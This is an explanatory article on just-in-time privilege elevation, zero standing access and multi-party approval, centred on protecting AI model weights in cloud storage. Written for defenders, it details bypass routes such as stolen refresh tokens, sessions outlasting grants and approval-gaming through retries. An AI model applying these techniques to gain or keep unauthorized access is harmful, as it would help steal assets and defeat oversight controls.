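# Just-in-time privilege elevation, zero standing access and break-glass procedures

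## What standing privilege is and what is meant to replace it

Standing privilege is a powerful access right that an account holds all the time, even when no one is using it. The usual proposal for replacing it is just-in-time (JIT) elevation, in which an account keeps only ordinary rights, gains extra ones when a task needs them, and loses them after a set time. Suppose two engineers at a company that trains large AI models both need to read a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. One can read them at any time because her account has had that right since she joined the team. The other must request access, give a reason and wait for approval, and his access ends after two hours. Both can do the same work, but someone who steals her password can read the weights immediately, whereas someone who steals his after his access has lapsed must still get a request approved.

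### The terms and how they fit together

Standing privilege mostly accumulates without anyone deciding on it. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) call this "privilege creep" in *The Data Enclave Advantage*. Rights are easier to grant than to take away, so people who change jobs keep the rights from their old job. Their white paper promotes an architecture from their own company, AlienGiraffe AI, but the mechanism is easy to believe because people rarely complain about having too much access.

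Under JIT elevation, an organisation issues grants, which are approved, time-limited awards of a role or permission. An eligible member of a role may request it but holds none of its rights until a request succeeds. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in *Killing Standing Privileges* (2025), recommends grants of 30 to 60 minutes for routine administrative changes and a few hours for maintenance, with a documented justification for anything longer.

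A grant also needs a limit on its scope, because a time limit alone leaves the user with unrestricted power until the grant expires. Just-enough access confines the grant to the commands and resources that the task requires. The Cloud Security Alliance gives examples of roles for a single job, such as changing a database's credentials, that replace a general "owner" role.

Zero standing privilege, which Microsoft calls zero standing access, means that no person's account holds powerful rights by default. JIT elevation is a mechanism for reaching that state, but an organisation can use it for nearly all of its administrators and still fall short if a few old accounts keep their permanent rights.

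JIT elevation does not by itself imply that a person reviewed the request, because software can check a request against a policy and approve it. Multi-party authorization (also called two-party or dual authorization) is the separate rule that someone other than the requester must approve. Its purpose is to end unilateral access, meaning access that one person can obtain without anyone else's agreement. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues observe in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on practice at Google, that a second person can be much surer of what they are authorizing when they approve one narrow action than when they approve membership of a powerful group.

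Many organisations run all this on a privileged access management (PAM) platform, software that stores administrative credentials, issues grants and records privileged sessions. A failure in the platform or the policy behind it can cause a lockout, in which nobody can get the access needed to repair the system that grants access. Break-glass access is an emergency route for this situation. It bypasses normal approval or normal systems, sets off an alarm and leads to a review afterwards. Barrett and colleagues use the term for a route that bypasses the authorization system completely, while Bistolfi and colleagues use it for an urgent request that several people approve and that expires quickly. The second arrangement is stricter, but it doesn't help if the request system itself has broken.

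A system described as having zero standing privilege can still contain some. A break-glass credential that works at any hour is a standing privilege. The PAM platform is also highly privileged at all times, and somebody can edit its rules. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could reach a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara can change the list, and whether O'Hara can change who may change it. An organisation that claims zero standing privilege has to make the same checks on the administrators of its access system.

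### Three adversaries

The value of a temporary grant depends on whether the attacker is a thief with a stolen account, an authorized insider acting alone, or an insider with an accomplice.

Suppose a thief has tricked an employee out of a password, or found it in an exposed file, and logs in as that employee. If the account has standing privilege, the thief can use it immediately. Otherwise, the thief has to request a grant of privilege in the employee's name or wait until the employee obtains one. If software approves requests automatically, this may be only a small obstacle, though the request leaves a record. If a colleague must approve them, the thief also has to fool someone who may know that the employee is on holiday.

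Barrett and colleagues point out a weakness in that defence. In a large company, the requester and approver usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one machine may be able to take over both and approve the request. They describe a remedy called three-factor authorization, in which the requester must confirm risky operations on a separate, hardened phone. On its own, this does not protect against an insider, because the insider has the phone.

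An authorized insider is an employee or contractor who holds, or may legitimately request, access to the protected asset. An insider acting alone can pick a plausible moment and give a true reason, so a two-hour expiry does little to stop them. Multi-party authorization is the relevant control, but its effectiveness depends on what the approver can see. The approver judges a stated purpose and a list of permissions, and an insider's purpose may look ordinary.

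An insider with an accomplice can defeat the simplest version of that rule, in which the requester chooses the approver. The accomplice approves the request, and the rule adds only a second name to the log. The accomplice need not be willing. A study by the research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting model weights lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among the ways into a company. The remaining defences are those that apply to every grant regardless of who approved it, such as a limit on how much data a session can move and a review by someone outside the pair.

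RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, most of them from security and AI companies or government. They generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their estimates of how feasible it is to recruit or coerce them varied widely. On RAND's five-level scale of security, multi-party authorization first appears at the third level, the lowest one meant to withstand insiders.

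These controls are also meant to prevent accidents. Barrett and colleagues give as much weight to the honest engineer who could make an outage worse with a typing error as they do to adversaries. Preventing such mistakes may be reason enough for an operator to remove standing access, but a later drop in outages would not show that theft had become harder.

### Why model weights are a special case

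The owner of a stolen password can quickly change it, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of model weights, so a thief needs to succeed only once.

RAND bases its argument on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (pieces of words) with a trained model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. The thief still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. They can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

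Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the idea that reliably recording a compromise might substitute for preventing it. For example, an army that learns the enemy has read its tactical plan can draw up another. This works only if the owner can make the loss harmless after learning of it. If weights are stolen, a perfect log may identify the culprit and deter the next one, but it can't bring back the copy. A time limit doesn't prevent theft if someone can copy out the whole file before the grant expires, but it reduces the hours in which a copy is possible and the number of accounts that could make one.

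Model weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind a model. The weights of leading models run to terabytes, so an unauthorized transfer is easier to notice than the theft of a short document. Most work with a model also doesn't require unrestricted read access to the full weights, and RAND recommends software interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can convey some of it. Temporary access grants suit assets kept in known locations with controlled entry points, which describes weights fairly well as long as the developer keeps track of every copy.

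Experts disagree about how many people should have access to model weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number with authorized access falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. JIT elevation does not settle this, because a company with no standing privilege can still have five hundred people eligible to request access.

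### Where the idea came from

*Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the principles to a 1974 article in which Jerome Saltzer described the security of Multics, an early multi-user computer system. The following year, he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial that security engineers still cite.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles matter most here. Least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with the fewest rights the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Separation of privilege favors a lock with two keys over a lock with one, because different people can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and gave bank deposit boxes and nuclear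 launch orders as examples. The principle does not protect against two keyholders acting together.

The same tutorial describes something close to a modern approval rule, called a "prescript", which a user must follow before access so that human judgment can intervene. A prescript could write the user's name to a log, impose a day's delay, or wait until a second person attempted the same change. Saltzer and Schroeder considered the idea essential for modelling how real institutions check authority, and noted that existing systems had hardly developed it.

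In practice, administrators got the Unix command sudo, which lets a user with ordinary rights run chosen commands with an administrator's powers. A mistaken deletion typed in an ordinary session therefore does less harm. Users usually exercise these powers only when they invoke sudo, but nobody else has to approve each use, and the entitlement stays in place between uses.

Password vaults were another approach to the problem. Palo Alto Networks' *The Next Chapter of Identity Security Begins With Privilege* (2025) describes early PAM as locking up the passwords of a few administrators, changing them regularly and recording every session. A vault controls who can get the password, but the account itself keeps its rights around the clock. This is why the research firm Gartner called the remaining risk high even where companies had PAM tools, in a summary that the vendor SSH quotes in *Zero Standing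 Privileges (ZSP)*.

Cloud computing made it practical to remove standing privilege more thoroughly. Cloud providers let a person or program take on a role, a named bundle of permissions, using a token that expires, so the powerful account need not exist between tasks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, cloud services also made standing privilege worse, because each large provider offers tens of thousands of separate permissions and roles tend to collect more than they need.

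SSH credits Gartner with the phrase "zero standing privileges". Gartner (2020) forecast that such arrangements would cover 40 percent of privileged activity by 2022. The forecast circulated through Centrify, a seller of PAM software, and does not show how many organisations made the change.

### What kinds of evidence exist

To settle whether replacing standing privilege prevents theft, researchers would need to randomly assign companies to keep it or give it up, then compare their losses. Companies are unlikely to volunteer, so the case for replacing it rests on several weaker kinds of evidence.

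Given certain assumptions, one can calculate exactly how much a time limit shortens the period in which a stolen account is dangerous, or how a second approver changes the risk. The results depend heavily on those assumptions, especially that the two approvers fail independently.

Operators' own accounts are the best source on design, but they seldom include failure rates. The chapter by Barrett and colleagues is typical in that it explains in detail which threats a second approver covers and why an approver may hesitate to refuse a senior colleague, but gives no figures for how often approvers refuse, how often engineers use the emergency route, or how many attacks the controls stopped. Access logs can supply some of those numbers, but identifying a dishonest request that was approved requires other evidence.

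Breach reports show step by step how real attackers proceeded, but they cover only attacks that succeeded and were discovered and disclosed. An attempt that failed because nobody approved a request is rarely reported. The most skilled operations are also missing. RAND warns that an analysis based on detected attacks would systematically underestimate advanced ones, so it relied heavily on expert scoring, which has its own weaknesses.

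Another problem is inferring the cause of breaches only from companies that suffered them. Bistolfi and colleagues find standing permissions in each of several well-known incidents and conclude that those permissions were to blame. They do not compare these cases with companies that had the same permissions and suffered no breach, or that had removed them and suffered one anyway. They also count a database that the security firm DarkBeam left open to the internet without any login as a standing permission for everybody. Almost any configuration mistake would support their conclusion under a definition that wide. The Cloud Security Alliance gives a figure, which it attributes to Verizon, that nearly 80 percent of breaches involve misused credentials, but this figure does not separate administrators' accounts from ordinary ones.

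Vulnerability research can prove that a PAM platform has an exploitable flaw, but not how often attackers exploit it. Experiments on human approvers can isolate how one factor, such as the number of requests, affects how carefully people check, although the participants usually have less at stake than an engineer on duty. Court records describe insiders in unusual detail, some of it given under oath, but cover only those who were caught and prosecuted. Written standards establish what an organisation must have in place. An auditor can confirm that every grant has a second signature without learning whether the second person read the request.

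## How a temporary grant of access works, step by step

Suppose a researcher called Ruth has to find out why a model's training went wrong. She needs to read one checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training, and expects the work to take two hours. The checkpoint is in cloud storage that she cannot normally open. To get access, she has to be eligible, log in securely, give a reason, pass an automatic policy check and obtain a colleague's approval. The system then grants her access, records her session and ends her access on time, and somebody reviews what she did.

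The examples here come from three products. Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM) and Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager are services that customers turn on in those companies' clouds. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes temporary elevated access management (TEAM), a design that customers download and run themselves. The companies' documentation is reliable on what each setting does, but it doesn't show how many customers use the stricter settings.

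### From eligibility to approval

Ruth can request only access that someone has made available to her in advance through what Google calls an entitlement. According to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, an entitlement lists who may make a request, which roles they would receive, whether they must give a reason and who must approve. It also sets the maximum length of a grant, from 30 minutes to seven days. An entitlement can name a whole team, but only the member who makes a request receives the roles. Ruth's employer has an entitlement called "checkpoint-debug", which lets members of her team request read access to stored checkpoints for up to four hours, with one approval.

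AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes a system, TEAM, that has separate policies for requesting and approving access. In TEAM, users can't submit a request that needs approval if nobody has the authority to approve it.

Next, Ruth must prove her identity. PIM can require multifactor authentication (a second proof, such as a prompt on her phone) when she activates a role. But Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* notes that users may see no new prompt if they passed one earlier in the same session. A thief who has taken over Ruth's session might therefore activate the role without needing her phone. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings Part 3* (2026) reports that many organisations rely on this basic check even for Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra.

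A company can close that gap with Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of sign-in rules, by requiring fresh authentication at every activation. Even then, Ruth can activate other roles without another check for ten minutes after she authenticates. Conditional Access can also require her to use a company-managed device. However, PIM applies this condition only at activation, so she could then use the role from a personal laptop unless a separate rule covers all her sign-ins.

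Compass Security describes how a thief could exploit this with a stolen refresh token, a credential that software often holds to renew a user's access without another login. Someone who has Ruth's token can wait until she activates the role, then use it to obtain her elevated rights. Strong authentication at activation protects the request much better than the two hours of access that follow.

Ruth then fills in the request. The fields below follow the sample record in Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*, but the values are invented.

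| Field | Ruth's request |
|---|---|
| Requester | ruth@example.com |
| Entitlement | checkpoint-debug |
| Role | Read stored files |
| Resource | The folder holding the step 48,000 checkpoint of one training run |
| Requested duration | 7,200 seconds |
| Start | Immediately (she could schedule it up to seven days ahead) |
| Justification | "Outputs break after step 48,000. Need to inspect the weights. Ticket ML-2217." |
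| Other people to notify | The security team's address |

The ticket number is weaker evidence than it looks. PIM and TEAM can both collect one, but neither checks it against a ticketing system, so Ruth could make one up. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* suggests giving a software account the power to approve requests after looking up the ticket. This would catch an invented number, but not a real ticket that Ruth opened herself five minutes earlier or one that has nothing to do with the weights.

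For model weights, the resource field matters most, because it determines whether Ruth can read one checkpoint or all of them. Google lets requesters narrow a grant to named resources or to resources whose names share a prefix, but this feature is in preview and requires a paid security tier. In TEAM, a request specifies one AWS account and one permission set (a bundle of permissions), so an administrator who wants to limit access to one checkpoint must write that limit into the permission set in advance. Doing this for every new checkpoint is extra work, so many administrators will probably use a permission set that covers the whole store.

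An access broker checks the request against policy and issues the temporary right. Avirneni (2025), in *Decoupling Identity from Access*, gives a sample policy that denies everything by default and allows a request only if the identity, resource and action all match a rule. His paper concerns automated software pipelines, but the same logic works for people. For Ruth, the broker must confirm that she belongs to an eligible team, that the entitlement covers the checkpoint and that two hours is under the four-hour limit. Avirneni also warns against "approval by convention", in which a colleague agrees in a chat message but no system checks for that message before giving access, so Ruth could open the checkpoint without the colleague's approval.

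Ruth's request now goes by email to the people who can approve it. Microsoft recommends naming at least two, presumably so that requests can still be approved when one person is away. TEAM never lets people approve their own requests, but it allows approvers from the requester's own team. A TEAM approver for an account can approve any permission set in it, so someone trusted to approve a small repair can also approve full administrative access there.

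Google allows up to two levels of approval in sequence, with up to five approvals at each, and a single refusal ends the request. In its sample entitlement, the same user, Alex, can approve at both levels, so a company that copied the sample should check that a different person approves at the second. Unanswered requests in Google's service expire after 24 hours. Requests for group access in PIM have the same limit, which customers cannot change, according to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*.

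Ruth's colleague Daniel approves her request after seven minutes. None of the three products can establish whether he read it.

### The session and the record it leaves

After Daniel approves the request, Google's service adds an entry to the storage's access policy that gives Ruth the role until a stated time. TEAM temporarily links her identity to a permission set and an account. PIM activates her assignment. In each case, Ruth keeps her usual login and gains additional rights.

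If the company has turned on full logging, the records of her work might look like this:

| Time | Event | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Ruth requests access. The approval deadline is 10:02 tomorrow. | Access system |
| 10:09 | Daniel approves and gives a reason. | Access system |
| 10:10 | The grant becomes active. | Access system and storage policy log |
| 10:14 | Ruth lists the files in the checkpoint folder. | Storage log |
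| 10:16 | Ruth's debugging machine reads every file in the folder. | Storage log |
| 10:31 | Ruth runs a script that loads the weights. | Session recording on the machine |
| 12:10 | The grant ends and the service removes the role. | Access system and storage policy log |

The 10:16 entry is the most important one for detecting theft, and also the most likely to be missing. AWS's main audit log, CloudTrail, records control-plane actions, which are commands that create, change or delete cloud resources. Each entry includes an identifier for the person responsible. Customers normally have to turn on separate logging to record when someone reads the contents of a stored file. If Ruth's employer had not done so, a reviewer could see that she had access for two hours but not that she copied the whole checkpoint.

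Session recording captures what a person does on a machine, as typed commands or as video of the screen. AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* lists a CyberArk product that can record every session, as some other commercial products do. A recording of Ruth's commands would show that she ran a script, but a reviewer would need a copy of the script to know what it did. Recording on a relay between Ruth and the machine is better than recording on the machine itself, where someone with administrative rights may be able to stop the recorder or edit its files.

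Ruth can end the grant early if she finishes in forty minutes, and Google suggests that organisations make this a habit. Otherwise, the two-hour grant ends at 12:10. She can keep using the copy of the checkpoint on her debugging machine indefinitely after the grant ends, unless the machine deletes its disk or policy kept the files from leaving storage.

Someone other than Ruth and Daniel should then compare the request with the activity, to check whether Ruth read only the checkpoint she named and whether more data left the storage than debugging required. TEAM has a separate auditor role for this, which can view every request and session but cannot approve anything.

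*Pim How To Use Audit Log* (2026), which tracks a change in Microsoft's documentation, explains that one activation in PIM can leave audit log entries with several correlation identifiers, because the request, the approval and the activation may run as separate operations. A reviewer who searches for only one of them may find the activation but not the approval. Microsoft now advises using the role assignment request identifier, which stays the same from request to deactivation.

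PIM keeps this log for 30 days unless the customer exports it. Google also deletes its grant records 30 days after a grant ends, although the audit log entries last longer. A company that reviews access quarterly using only the product's own screens would therefore miss about two-thirds of each quarter.

### Ways of issuing the right

Timed group membership is probably the simplest method for an existing company to add. A group such as "checkpoint-readers" always has the right to read checkpoints, and Ruth belongs to it for two hours. Microsoft also supports the reverse arrangement, in which Ruth stays in the group permanently and activates a role for which the group is eligible. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* says that PIM adds and removes members within seconds. The change may take much longer to reach the application Ruth is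 using, because some applications store group membership and don't check it again.

The delay grows when groups in one vendor's system control access to another vendor's cloud. In an AWS example, a user joins a Microsoft group for one hour to get a role in AWS. When the hour ends, the user may keep access to the application for up to another hour. A session opened just before that access ends lasts one more hour, so the user can have access for up to three hours in total. AWS corrected its description of these times in June 2025, which suggests they are easy to get wrong.

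Temporary ownership of a group can outlast its expiry, because Microsoft does not allow the removal of a group's last active owner. Suppose Ruth activates temporary ownership of a group, and its only permanent owner then leaves the company. When Ruth's ownership expires, PIM keeps trying to remove her as an owner for 30 days. If the group has no new owner by then, PIM stops trying and Ruth remains an owner indefinitely.

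Short-lived role credentials are temporary keys that the cloud provider issues when Ruth takes on a role. In AWS, these keys last one hour by default, but administrators can extend this to 12. According to AWS's *Solution workflow*, Ruth can't open new sessions after a TEAM grant ends, but existing ones can continue until their keys expire. If she opened a 12-hour session in the last minute of a two-hour grant, she could read the checkpoint for almost 14 hours in total. TEAM shows session activity for only one hour after a grant ends, on the assumption that sessions last an hour, so a reviewer would have to look in CloudTrail for any later activity.

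These keys are hard to cancel early. Ending Ruth's session in the AWS sign-in portal leaves her active role sessions running, according to AWS's *View and end active sessions for your workforce users*. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that blocks a role's existing sessions, but it affects everyone using the role, including colleagues in the middle of a repair.

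AWS's *Revoke user access* describes how to cut off one person's access. An administrator first adds the user to a deny rule, which the company must already have prepared, and then removes all assignments, deletes the portal session and disables the user. The deny rule must stay in place for at least 12 hours, because any session still valid when the rule is lifted regains its permissions. A company that holds valuable weights should practise this procedure before it needs it.

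Google's approach mostly prevents a login from extending access past the time limit, because the limit is part of the storage's own access policy. The system can refuse Ruth at 12:11 even if her login is still valid. Google warns that changes take time to spread through its systems, so the cutoff may not be exact.

Many organisations use the SSH protocol to log in to servers. Traditionally, an administrator copies Ruth's public key to each server she needs, where it stays until someone deletes it. NHIMG's *The Ultimate Guide to Non-Human Identities Report* warns that such keys remain on laptops and shared systems. With certificates, a central authority signs Ruth's key together with her name and an expiry time. Each server trusts the authority, so it accepts the certificate until it expires and doesn't need its own copy of Ruth's key. In an example from NHIMG, an engineer uses software called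 Teleport to get a similar two-hour certificate for a cluster of machines, and every command is recorded.

The certificate expires on its own, but a connection opened with it may last longer, because a standard SSH server checks the expiry time when the connection opens and can leave it open afterwards. To cancel a certificate early, the organisation must send a list of revoked certificates to every server. The authority's signing key also becomes extremely valuable, since anyone who obtains it can produce certificates for any user.

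Another option is to create an account for the task and delete it afterwards. BeyondTrust's *Entitle + AWS* says the company's product can create temporary permission sets or temporary AWS accounts. An AWS account is an environment that contains resources, so deleting one can remove much of what the task left behind. Deleting an ordinary server login may leave files, running programs and scheduled jobs in place, and the logs then refer to a user who no longer exists. If the deletion fails, the server still has a powerful account that nobody expects to be there.

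A password vault lends Ruth access to an account that already exists. The vault either shows her the password or, more safely, logs her in without revealing it. When she finishes, the vault connects to the server and changes the password. Vaults remain common because they work with old equipment that supports only passwords. But the account keeps its privileges when no one is using it, and changing the password may not end a session that is already open. If the change fails, any password Ruth was shown still works. The server's log contains only the shared account's name, so a reviewer must use the vault's record to identify who used it. That is possible only if the vault lends the account to one person at a time.

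For Ruth's checkpoint, the best of these methods is a time limit in the storage's own policy, because it can be limited to the exact files and applies each time she tries to read them. A vault is the weakest, since it would usually give her an account with much broader rights. None of these methods affects the copy on her machine.

### Where standing privilege survives

The most obvious leftover access is a permanent assignment that nobody removed. PIM lets administrators make people eligible for a role, but it can also let them make people active in the role with no end date. These users never request access, so PIM's activation checks never apply to them. Administrators can find these assignments by listing every active assignment without an end date, including those that come through groups. In AWS, the list must include access that administrators assigned directly in the identity service,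 because TEAM does not manage it.

Tokens and sessions that outlive their grants are harder to see. In Microsoft's system, access tokens last for one hour by default, and Microsoft rechecks a user's rights when the software renews the token. An organisation can estimate the longest possible access by adding the length of the grant, the delay in removing it and the longest session. It should also test this estimate by opening a session in the last minute of a grant and repeating a harmless read until it fails. Searching the logs for actions taken after a grant ended shows whether people are using this extra time.

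Ruth's read-only role doesn't let her create new ways in, but many administrative roles would. During a two-hour grant, an administrator could create a permanent key, add a second account or schedule a program to run every night, and that access would continue after the grant expired. A reviewer can catch this by comparing lists of accounts, keys, role assignments and scheduled jobs from before and after the grant, or by searching the log for anything the person created during it. For weights, the comparison should include copies of checkpoints and of the disks that held them.

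Automatic approval can also make temporary access nearly permanent again. Google offers a setting to activate grants without approval, and recommends it for emergency responders. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, an undated design document from a marketing software company, describes, for example, a "daily" entitlement that needs a colleague's approval and an "on-call" entitlement that does not. The on-call entitlement is available from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. every day and grants the powerful Owner role for up to two hours at a time.

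That makes 119 of the 168 hours in a week. The two entitlements also overlap for five hours each weekday, so if a colleague refuses a request at 4 p.m., a developer eligible for both can wait an hour and proceed without approval. The document is partly a proposal, and according to Google's current documentation, its service does not support the Owner role, so Emarsys may run something different. The design is still better than the previous arrangement, in which all developers and operators permanently held the Owner role.

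An organisation can find such arrangements by listing every policy that requires no human approver, then counting the people eligible under each one and the hours in which they can use it. Grants that someone renews as soon as they expire deserve the same attention. In Google's service, a person with a seven-day limit could hold a role all year with 53 requests. The list may be hard to compile. In a forum post, *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, a user with hundreds of these policies complains that the service cannot search across an organisation and that each query must name a specific location.

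The people who write the access rules can hold more power than those who request access under them. To create an entitlement in Google's service, an administrator needs permission to change the project's access policy, and could usually use that permission to add the role directly, without a request. In TEAM, group membership determines who may request and approve, so whoever manages the groups could become an approver.

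PIM has a less obvious version of the problem when activation depends on Conditional Access, because the people who manage those sign-in rules can weaken them, remove them or block eligible users. Microsoft's fallback requires multifactor authentication if no rule exists, but it does not apply if someone turns an existing rule off, sets it to report without enforcing, or exempts a user. An administrator could therefore exempt one account while the configuration still looks intact.

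An organisation can find these people by tracing who can change the policy, the groups and the sign-in rules, and who can change those people's rights, as Saltzer and Schroeder did for O'Hara's file. The roles that allow these changes should be temporary and need approval from someone outside the group that holds them. Every change to the rules should also alert people who cannot make such changes. Emarsys's design does part of this by requiring a one-hour entitlement and a colleague's approval to change access rules. However, its on-call role would probably allow the same changes at night without approval.

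The broker itself needs standing privilege to grant rights. Avirneni calls a compromised or misconfigured broker a single point of failure. AWS tells customers to run TEAM in an account with no unrelated workloads and to restrict access to that account. Commercial products have the same need. BeyondTrust's product uses a permanent integration role in the customer's cloud. Keeper's *Using privileged cloud JIT elevation with IdP authentication* describes a gateway that must be able to reach the customer's AWS environment when users open machines or databases there through the vault.

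An organisation can check its broker by listing what the broker's account may do, who can log in as it and who can change its software. It should then match every right the broker has issued to an approved request. A right without a matching request could come from a software fault or from someone who has found a way to get rights without approval. The matching has to run on a system that the broker's administrators do not control, because otherwise the person who issued the extra right could also delete the evidence.

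## What calculation says about time limits and second approvers

Suppose forty engineers at Ruth's company can read stored checkpoints. The company and its numbers are invented to show which assumptions matter, not to estimate any real company's risk. If all forty have permanent access, a thief could use a stolen account in any of the week's 168 hours, so there are 40 × 168 = 6,720 privileged account-hours a week. If the company replaces permanent access with thirty grants a week of two hours each, the total falls to 60 account-hours, a cut of about 99%.

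The calculation multiplies two things that *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) defines separately, the attack surface (everyone with privileged access) and the attack window (how long privileges stay active). Bistolfi and colleagues claim that temporary access can "drastically reduce your attack surface" but give no calculation. The 99% figure could support this claim, but it is fragile, because a single forgotten account with permanent rights adds 168 hours a week, nearly three times as much as all thirty grants together.

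Account-hours also treat every right as equally dangerous and every hour of a grant as equally necessary. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, designed for AI agents that operate software tools. It counts the rights an agent could use but does not need at each step of a task, then adds up the counts. In twelve constructed tasks, the total averaged 117 for agents with full access, and 91 of that came from rights the task never required. Limiting agents to the rights needed for the task cut the total to 26. Issuing each right only when the agent first needed it cut the total to 13, and withdrawing it straight after use cut it to zero.

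The zero was guaranteed because the experimenters told the system exactly which right each step required, and the 117 depends on how many rights they put on the list. Still, most of the reduction came from narrowing the scope, before any right expired. By the same reasoning, if Ruth finishes in forty minutes and keeps her grant for two hours, two-thirds of the grant's account-hours are wasted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes charging for privilege by the minute to discourage this. In its invented example, an agent that requests write access only when ready to use it holds that access for six minutes and is charged 93 units, compared with 240 if it requests everything at the start for twenty minutes.

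### A thief who can wait

The 99% cut applies to a thief who tries a stolen account once, at a random moment, and would find it elevated about 0.9% of the time. A thief who keeps control of the account can wait for its owner to obtain a grant and then use that grant, for example with the stolen refresh token that Compass Security described.

Thirty grants a week among forty accounts average 0.75 per account per week. If grants arrive at random and fall evenly across the accounts, the chance that a given account receives at least one within *t* weeks is 1 − e^(−0.75*t*). That is about 19% within two days and 78% within two weeks, and the average wait is a little over nine days.

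If the thief needs only a few minutes, shortening grants from two hours to one would halve the account-hours but leave these chances unchanged, because they depend on how often grants occur. If engineers reacted to the shorter limit by splitting their work into twice as many sessions, the thief's average wait would fall to under five days.

Assuming an even spread also understates the company's risk. If one engineer who is often on call receives fifteen of the thirty grants, a thief in her account has about a 99% chance of seeing one within two days. The thief's position in the network matters even more. Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, modelled an intruder spreading through a real Windows network like an infection, using credentials that stay on a machine until the administrator logs out or the machine restarts. If all forty engineers do their privileged work through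 one server and the thief controls it, he can exploit any of the thirty grants and waits an average of 5.6 hours for one.

Powell's model assumes that stealing a credential always works and that nobody notices, so it shows which routes are open to an intruder but not how likely the intruder is to complete them. It is more useful for comparing defences. On that network, barring local accounts from remote logins and preventing machines from storing visiting users' credentials both substantially limited how far an intruder could spread.

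The longer a thief waits, the more chances the company has to find him. If it discovers stolen accounts at random, after a week on average, his chance of getting a grant first is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1), or 43%. If discovery takes two days on average, his chance is 18%. If it takes 191 days, the average time that intruders went undetected in a 2017 study cited by Powell, his chance is 95%. With permanent rights, he would have succeeded immediately in every case. Temporary access gives the company time to detect the theft, but it does little against this thief if the company rarely looks for stolen accounts.

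*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models a similar contest as a game in which an attacker and a defender can each seize control of a resource, and the defender does not immediately know when the attacker has done so. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to resetting passwords and replacing encryption keys. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, starts from a version in which both sides move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. In that version, if the thief retakes an account twice as often as the company resets it, a reset falls in half of the intervals between the thief's takeovers, on average halfway through. The company therefore controls the account only a quarter of the time.

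An expiring grant does less for the defender than a move in *FlipIt*, because the thief keeps the ordinary account and can use the next grant too. *FlipIt* also scores each side by its time in control. That suits a server that an attacker wants to keep using, but someone stealing weights needs only one long enough session.

### One approver, two approvers and who picks them

Requiring a second approver is a check on people who submit dishonest requests. It does not stop the waiting thief, because Daniel would be approving a genuine request from Ruth.

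Suppose twenty colleagues can approve requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of being willing to collude with a dishonest insider. If the insider can choose the approver, the chance that at least one colleague is willing is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance that the approver is willing is 1%. The table extends the calculation to other rules.

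| Approval rule | Chance that collusion succeeds |
|---|---|
| Requester chooses one approver | 18% |
| Requester chooses two approvers | 1.7% |
| System assigns one at random | 1% |
| System assigns one at random, and the requester can try ten times | 8% |
| System assigns two at random | 0.01% |

One randomly assigned approver is better than two whom the requester chooses. But the 18% is an upper limit because it assumes that the insider knows whom to ask, and approaching an honest colleague could expose the plot. The ranking of the first and third rules doesn't depend on the invented 1%. If 5% would collude, their chances become 64% and 5% respectively.

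The drawback of random assignment is that the colleague it picks may not understand the request. Academic conferences face the same trade-off when reviewers try to get assigned to a friend's paper. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020) tested partly random assignment on data from past conferences. The method could cap any malicious reviewer's chance of getting the paper they wanted at 50% while keeping over 90% of the best achievable match between reviewers and papers. It could also avoid assigning close associates to the same paper. An access system could likewise choose at random from colleagues who know the work, excluding the requester's manager and closest teammates.

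The ten-try row shows how easily an insider could defeat random assignment by withdrawing and resubmitting a request until it goes to the approver they want. A system can prevent this by sending a resubmitted request to the same approver.

Retrying matters more when approvers are careless. Suppose every approver has a 10% chance of approving a bad request without reading it properly. This rate is invented, and the real one would vary with workload. Someone who tries ten times would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Requiring two independent approvers reduces this to about 10%. Locking the account after the first refusal has the same effect without an extra approver. If only half of all refusals lead to a lock, someone who keeps trying succeeds 18% of the time.

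The average error rate can also be low when a few approvers are very careless. If two of the twenty colleagues approve everything and the other eighteen read every request, the average is still 10%. A requester who can choose the approver will go to one of those two and succeed every time, without recruiting anyone.

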